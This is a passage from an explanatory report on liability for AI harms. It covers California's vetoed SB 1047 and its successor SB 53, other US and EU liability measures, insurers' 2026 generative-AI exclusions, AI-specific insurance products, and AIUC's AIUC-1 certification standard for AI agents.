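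On August 21, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom that the new version was about halfway between the original bill and Anthropic's own proposal. It believed the benefits now "likely outweigh" the costs, but was not certain. One benefit was that the bill tied a developer's liability to the quality of its protocol, which would reward protocols that worked. Anthropic still worried that the state might use its powers over auditors to impose detailed rules, and that the Attorney General could seek injunctions "before any harm has occurred".

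### Could the state sue only after harm?

Under the final bill, the state could have sought penalties from developers only if a model had caused harm or there was an imminent threat to public safety. The August amendments removed that condition for injunctions, so the Attorney General could have asked a court to enforce any duty in the bill. Commentators often describe the bill as allowing the state to sue only after a model had caused harm, which leaves out imminent threats and is wrong about injunctions.

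If a developer had released a model without hiring an auditor and no harm resulted, the Attorney General could have obtained a penalty only if the violation created an imminent threat. But a court could have ordered the developer to hire an auditor and imposed further sanctions if it disobeyed. The amendments also deleted a passage that expressly allowed courts to order a developer to shut down or delete its model. The bill kept the courts' general power to grant injunctions, so a judge might still have ordered a shutdown in a serious case.

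The state could also have fined some other businesses even if no harm had occurred. A cloud provider that failed to check a customer capable of training a covered model risked a penalty of up to $50,000 for a first violation. The claim that the bill applied only after harm is therefore inaccurate for the version the legislature passed, although it fairly describes what Anthropic had asked for.

### Innovation, open models and existing law

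The technology industry lobbied hard against the bill (Brice, 2024, *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*). Opponents feared that it would become a national standard in practice and slow the development of AI. The California Chamber of Commerce argued that liability should rest with the person who meant to do harm, not with a developer who cannot foresee or prevent every misuse.

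This objection was strongest for open models, because a developer that has published a model's weights cannot take them back. The chamber also feared that developers would have to build an off switch into every copy. In June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection addressed that concern by requiring developers to be able to shut down altered copies only if those copies were under their control.

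The committee was less sure about altered models. The bill's June text kept the original developer responsible for a copy that someone else had fine-tuned (trained further on new data) with up to 3 × 10^25 operations, almost a third of the computing power needed for the bill to cover a model. But OpenAI had reported that a model's behaviour starts to change after 50 to 100 training examples, and the committee doubted whether any developer could guarantee safety against so much later training.

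Legislators added a cost threshold in August but worded it badly. Read literally, the final definition of an altered copy included a fine-tuned model only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million, which left out the cheap alterations most likely to remove a model's safeguards. The developer would still have had to consider such alterations in its tests, but it is unclear how far a court would have held it responsible for them.

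Supporters replied that the bill applied only to very expensive models and required precautions that leading developers already claimed to take. Wiener told a committee that developers would not need a licence or government permission to release a model, according to a transcript published by CalMatters. Supporters also pointed out that developers could already be sued for negligence. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis of an early version of the bill, cites the rule that Californians are responsible for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care.

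That reply rebuts the claim that the bill invented liability for developers, but the bill would still have changed their legal position. It would have settled that developers owed a duty to guard against catastrophic misuse, let the state enforce that duty, and required records that could be used as evidence. Careless developers would have been much easier to sue, while those that were already careful would mainly have had more compliance work.

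Weil thought the bill asked too little. He was writing in May about an earlier version, but most of his criticisms apply equally to the final text:

- Developers would be liable only if they failed to take the required precautions. If nobody had yet thought of a better precaution, the state could hardly prove that a developer should have taken it. Weil wanted strict liability instead.
- The limits on penalties depended on the cost of training, which may have little to do with risk. A $200 million model that could help design a pathogen would have the same limit as a harmless one that cost as much to train.
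- Developers did not have to carry liability insurance.

### The votes and the veto

The Senate approved SB 1047 by 32 votes to 1 in May, and the Assembly passed an amended version by 48 to 16 on August 28, according to FastDemocracy's record of the bill's progress, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). The Senate accepted the Assembly's changes the next day by 30 to 9.

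Newsom's main objection in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) was that the bill selected models by cost and computing power rather than by risk; he did not discuss the liability clauses. He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the law could give the public a "false sense of security". He also objected that it would have applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, even if no one used the model in a high-risk setting.

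Newsom's objection to the threshold resembles Weil's objection to the penalties, since both thought training cost was a poor measure of danger. But a liability rule needs a simple threshold less than a regulation does, because a court can examine the risk that a particular model posed, while a developer has to know before training whether it must write a protocol and hire an auditor. The veto did not reject liability as such, since Newsom also opposed waiting for a major catastrophe before acting and called for "clear and enforceable" consequences for bad actors.

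### SB 53 and later proposals

In 2025 Wiener introduced SB 53, which the *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53 (September 5, 2025)* presents as a successor to SB 1047. Newsom signed it that September. The law requires large frontier developers to publish their approach to catastrophic risk and report serious safety incidents to the state, and the Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. It does not contain SB 1047's general duty of reasonable care or its clauses on damages.

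A $1 million penalty is small for a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on training, so SB 53 may matter more for the evidence it creates. If a developer publishes a safety policy and then ignores it, an injured person can use the policy in an ordinary negligence case to show what the developer considered reasonable. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, also relies on safety plans and incident reports. AB 316, a narrower California law, addresses liability directly. Since January 2026, it has barred companies that develop, modify or use AI from defending themselves in court by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously.

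Two 2025 bills in the US Congress would change AI developers' liability, one by expanding it and the other by limiting it. The AI LEAD Act, from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would let people sue under federal law over defective AI systems. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would protect developers from certain lawsuits when professionals such as doctors use their products, provided the developers publish technical information about them. Neither passed in 2025, and both will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress enacts them first.

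The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have helped victims by letting courts order companies to disclose evidence and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the AI system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive remains in place and applies to products placed on the market after December 8, 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, so people who suffer injury or property damage from a defective system can claim compensation without proving that the developer was careless.

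## What insurers did: exclusions, AI policies and the AIUC-1 standard

Some insurers may have been liable for harm caused by AI under policies that never mention it. Fenwick's *The End of 'Silent AI'?*, a law firm's guide for policyholders, describes how insurers began to withdraw this accidental cover ahead of the 2026 renewals. A smaller group of insurers and start-ups wrote policies specifically for AI.

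### Silent cover

Insurers call cover "silent" when a policy pays for AI losses only because nothing in it rules them out. It can arise in three common kinds of business insurance:

- General liability insurance covers bodily injury, property damage and some other harms, such as libel.
- Technology errors-and-omissions insurance covers customers' financial losses when a technology product or service fails.
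- Cyber insurance covers data breaches and attacks on computer systems.

A shopping agent could lead to claims under all three if it sold a dangerous chemical to a child, placed thousands of wrong orders and leaked its customers' card numbers.

Recamara (2026), in *What the Gemini and Claude hacking incidents mean for cyber insurers*, reports an industry finding that most of insurers' exposure to AI agents comes from policies not designed for autonomous systems. This silent cover may compensate victims, but it gives AI companies little reason to be careful. An insurer that has not asked about a customer's AI cannot charge more for an unsafe system or require safeguards.

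Silent cover would also do little after a catastrophe. Suppose hackers working for a foreign government used an AI model to shut down a power grid. Most policies already exclude war-like acts and the failure of critical infrastructure, and insurers are extending the war exclusion. *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*, from the Big “I”, a US association of insurance agents, quotes new wording that applies the exclusion "regardless of the means used, including cyber means". Governments often attack through criminal gangs or other proxies, so the insurer and policyholder would probably end up in court over whether the attack counted as war. Even if the policyholder won, the payout would be capped at the policy's limit for a single event.

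### The exclusions of 2026

Verisk, a data company, drafts standard policy wording that many US insurers use. In January 2026 it introduced three optional forms that insurers can attach to a policy to remove losses "arising out of" generative AI. Big “I”'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* sets out what each one does:

| Form | Policy it changes | Losses it removes |
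|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only, such as libel |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed operations, which covers goods already sold and work already finished | Bodily injury and property damage |

Verisk defines generative AI as a machine-based learning system, trained on data, that can create "content or responses", including text, images, audio, video and code. Chatbots and coding agents clearly qualify. A system that only scores loan applications probably does not, though an insurer could argue that a score is a response. The definition does not distinguish between a company's own AI and a tool it rents from a supplier.

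The insurer W.R. Berkley wrote a much broader "absolute" exclusion for three other kinds of policy: directors' and officers', errors-and-omissions, and fiduciary liability, which covers people who manage employee benefit plans. It excludes claims over any actual or alleged use, deployment or development of AI "by any person or entity". According to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), it also applies to a policyholder's failure to spot AI-generated content from someone else. An accounting firm might therefore lose cover because a subcontractor drafted part of a report with a chatbot.

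Insurers generally file new wording with state regulators before using it, so filed exclusions are easier to count than those in use. Insuraviews, a company that tracks these filings, analysed more than 40,000 forms from January 1 to April 21, 2026. According to Big "I", 38% were exclusions, though that includes exclusions for subjects such as toxic chemicals and human trafficking. About 40% of the generative AI exclusions were for umbrella and excess policies, which pay once a company has used up its ordinary cover and would be needed after a very large accident.

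Regulators had approved just over 41% of the AI exclusions in that sample and rejected fewer than 1%, so most of the rest were presumably still pending. Their objections were often that the wording was too broad or did not define generative AI properly. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*, citing The Information, reports an approval rate above 80% for requests from Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers.

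An insurer with an approved form may leave it unused or add it only to the policies of its riskiest customers. Some exclusions took effect in January, but in July 2026 Joe Lam, the Verisk executive who helped write the three forms, told Insurance Journal that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them. George Lewin-Smith, co-founder of Testudo, which sells cover to companies that lose theirs to an exclusion, had predicted that 95% of insurers would adopt them immediately. Nothing published so far confirms his prediction.

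### Why insurers are pulling back

Insurers normally set prices from past claims, and AI has produced few. The broker Gallagher reported 137% more AI-related lawsuits in 2025 than in 2024, though Carrier Management notes that the underlying data came from Testudo, which gains when companies worry about being sued. The number of lawsuits is also a poor guide to how much insurers will eventually have to pay. Lam argues that exclusions keep insurers in the market, because an underwriter who could not exclude a new risk might refuse the customer altogether.

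Insurers also worry that many customers will suffer losses at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million AI loss in a given year. It expects $10 million in claims, and if the losses are independent, the total will rarely exceed $20 million. If all the businesses rely on the same model and a single flaw would cause all their losses, the expected claims are still $10 million, but the insurer now has a 1% chance of owing $1 billion. An insurer that charged only a little more than the expected claims could then go bankrupt.

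Allen (2026) tests generative AI against nine criteria for an insurable risk in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Allen finds that generative AI fails three criteria and strains five more, mainly because insurers cannot see the risk they would take on. A business that cannot insure an AI system may decide not to use it, so Allen wants the government to help build a market in which insurance speeds up adoption.

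Slower adoption is not always bad, since some uses of AI may be too dangerous to be worth insuring. But a blanket exclusion treats careful and careless companies alike. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, proposes that insurers offer full cover only to customers that manage their AI well. This would preserve the incentive to be careful, provided insurers could tell whether customers were managing their AI well or only documenting that they were. An outright exclusion can also strengthen that incentive by removing moral hazard, but it has less effect on judgment-proof companies.

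### Policies written for AI

Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, has sold AI cover under the name aiSure since 2018, mainly for companies that guarantee the performance of the AI systems they sell. If a fraud detector catches less fraud than its seller guaranteed, for example, the insurance can fund the compensation the seller owes. In 2025, Armilla, a start-up that sells policies on behalf of insurers at the Lloyd's of London market, introduced liability cover for companies whose AI tools perform worse than expected. The policy pays legal costs and damages if a customer or another third party sues.

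Testudo, which also works through Lloyd's, designed its policy for businesses that use other companies' generative AI, such as a retailer with a customer-service chatbot. It covers financial loss from AI errors, defamation, intellectual property infringement, accidental disclosure of private data, bodily injury and property damage. At launch, Testudo would not insure developers of generative AI or vendors that customise their models. It also promised customers no "invasive, time-consuming audits", as Big “I” puts it. That may make the policy easier to sell, but insurers that inspect less have less influence over how carefully their customers behave.

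Demand for AI policies is still weak because large losses have not yet appeared, according to Risk & Insurance's *Worried About AI Risk?*. The policies are also small, with limits of $9 million to $50 million each (Parekh 2026, *AI: No Section 230 for AI*). The largest would cover a tenth of the $500 million in damage that California's SB 1047 set as the threshold for a catastrophic cyberattack.

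Frontier developers can buy more cover, but still far too little. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources put the amount much lower. A month earlier, Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Even $300 million is only a fifth of that settlement, which involved no injuries or physical damage. A policy of any size might not have covered the settlement, since insurers often exclude deliberate wrongdoing.

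### AIUC and its standard

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), the San Francisco start-up where Trout works, tries to make AI agents insurable by testing them. Rune Kvist, Brandon Wang and Rajiv Dattani launched it publicly on July 23, 2025, with $15 million from investors led by Nat Friedman, according to *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (Goldman, 2025). The investors included Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, where Kvist had been the first product hire. By September 2026 AIUC had raised $40 million, according to *AIUC $40m* (Neely, 2026).

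AIUC says it aims to help businesses adopt AI with confidence. It told Insurance Journal (2025) that companies hesitate to use agents because they don't know which ones to trust or who will be accountable if something goes wrong. AIUC offers a standard called AIUC-1, a certificate for agents that meet it, and insurance in case those agents still fail. Kvist compares the standard with SOC 2, a widely used audit framework for data security, and with Moody's credit ratings.

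The July 15, 2026 release of AIUC-1 contains 51 active requirements in six domains. AIUC reproduced it in its *Response to Consultation*, a submission to the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system.

| Domain | Requirements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | Keep one customer's data from reaching another |
| Security | 10 | Test the agent against attempts to hijack it |
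| Safety | 12 | Prevent harmful or out-of-scope answers |
| Reliability | 4 | Restrict the actions an agent can take through other software |
| Accountability | 15 | Name a person to approve each important change |
| Society | 2 | Guard against use in cyberattacks or for weapons of mass destruction |

Some AIUC-1 requirements are optional, such as flagging high-risk outputs for human review and letting people intervene while an agent is working. Each requirement is divided into core and supplementary controls. For the requirement to restrict an agent's actions, for instance, core controls include limiting the agent to approved functions and capping the number and value of its transactions. Requiring a person to approve sensitive actions is supplementary.

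AIUC revises the standard every quarter. In early 2026 it merged two requirements into others, but the total is still higher than the 49 that Aguardic, a software vendor, counted in an earlier version. Frequent revision helps the standard keep up with new attacks, but certificates issued a year apart may not mean the same thing.

### From audit to policy

Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide from a company that sells customer-service agents, describes four steps to a certificate:

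1. The company defines the product that it wants to certify and looks for obvious gaps.
2. It collects evidence, such as policies, contracts and technical settings, and fills the gaps.
3. The agent undergoes tests for false answers, unsafe actions and vulnerability to attack, and the company fixes the faults these reveal.
4. The auditor completes a report, and AIUC issues the certificate.

The process takes four to eight weeks, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group that contributed to the standard. An outside auditor accredited under AIUC-1, such as Schellman, examines the evidence, but AIUC runs the tests itself and repeats them every quarter. A company must go through a new assessment every year.

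Lovable, whose users build apps by chatting with an AI, went through this process in 2026. On July 22, Lovable (2026) announced that it was the first coding-agent platform to earn the certificate. The review covered 75 risks and all 51 requirements, according to Gustafsson, who announced the result to users. Several requirements are particularly relevant to coding agents. For example, an agent should detect a password that a user pastes into the chat and keep it out of the code it writes.

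The insurance is meant to pay if such safeguards fail. Stan (2026), in *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance*, reports that customers of a certified agent are covered through Lloyd's against the failures the standard aims to prevent. Lloyd's is a marketplace, so we can't tell from this which insurers would bear the loss. When AIUC launched, it said only that "the world's most trusted insurers" backed its policies and that these covered losses of up to $50 million, according to Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million*.

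ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, was an earlier customer. In February 2026 AIUC arranged what it called the first insurance policy for an AI agent, covering financial losses from false answers and data leaks (TBPN Digest, *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs*, 2026). In October, AIUC and the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, the main professional body for US accountants, announced a joint certification of the business risks of AI systems (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, 2026). The partnership could make AI audits far more common, since businesses already rely on accountants for SOC 2 reports.

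### Catastrophic misuse and frontier developers

The Society domain is the part of AIUC-1 most relevant to the disasters that concern Weil and the supporters of SB 1047. One of its two requirements covers cyberattacks and the other covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Both are mandatory, according to Aguardic, but they require little of a company, which must "implement or document" guardrails. The core control for each is a set of test results from the developer of the underlying model. Monitoring the agent for signs of misuse is supplementary.

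A start-up that builds its agent on another company's model can therefore meet the core of both requirements by obtaining documents that company has already produced. The text sets no limit on how dangerous a model can be before an agent built on it becomes ineligible. A separate requirement to vet model suppliers focuses on data handling, security and legal compliance.

AIUC-1 does not govern what frontier developers train, how long they test it or when they release it. If a frontier developer had one of its agents certified, the certificate would cover only that agent. The standard may still have a small indirect effect, because a developer that refused to test its models for dangerous capabilities would make it harder for its business customers to get certificates. But the leading developers already publish such tests.

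AIUC warns in its submission to the Financial Stability Board that testing the underlying model cannot show whether a bank has set up its own agent safely. Testing the agent has a similar limit, because a well-configured customer-service agent can pass every test even if its underlying model could help someone make a weapon through another product.

In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, AIUC co-founder Dattani (2026) proposes a separate institution for that problem, a mutual insurer owned by frontier AI companies and similar to the one Trout favours. It would enforce safety standards, review members' accidents and pool their safety research. No such insurer exists yet.

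### AIUC's commercial interest

AIUC writes the standard, tests the agents, issues the certificates and earns money from the insurance. Because it profits from certified agents, it has a reason to make certification easy. The comparison with Moody's is awkward, since Moody's took payment from the issuers of the mortgage securities that it rated too highly before the 2008 financial crisis.

Insurance should discourage lax certification, because it would lead to more claims. Stan makes this argument for AIUC-1, writing that someone "has to be willing to lose money if the controls fail". But AIUC may not be the one that loses money. *AIUC-1 Explained*, a guide from the AI security company Mindgard, says that AIUC earns commission on policies that a partner insurer underwrites. If so, the partner would bear the losses, and AIUC would suffer mainly if bad results led the partner to withdraw.

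AIUC acknowledges in its submission that it has a commercial interest in outside assurance, and says this is why it recommends no particular standard to regulators and wants assessors to disclose conflicts of interest. It also says that certificates should never replace a company's own judgement, and that heavy reliance on a few certifiers could create "correlated false confidence". Outside auditors provide a further check, though they examine evidence against rules that AIUC wrote. These precautions are sensible but do not remove the incentive to be lenient.

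The best test of certification would be whether certified agents cause fewer losses than similar uncertified agents. AIUC's submission contains no loss data, and there appears to be no published comparison. The first policy for an agent was issued only in February 2026, so there may be too few claims for a meaningful comparison. Even a lower loss rate might not be due to certification, because companies that volunteer for an audit may have been more careful to begin with. A more convincing study would follow the same agents before and after certification, or compare companies that passed with others that applied but had not yet been assessed.
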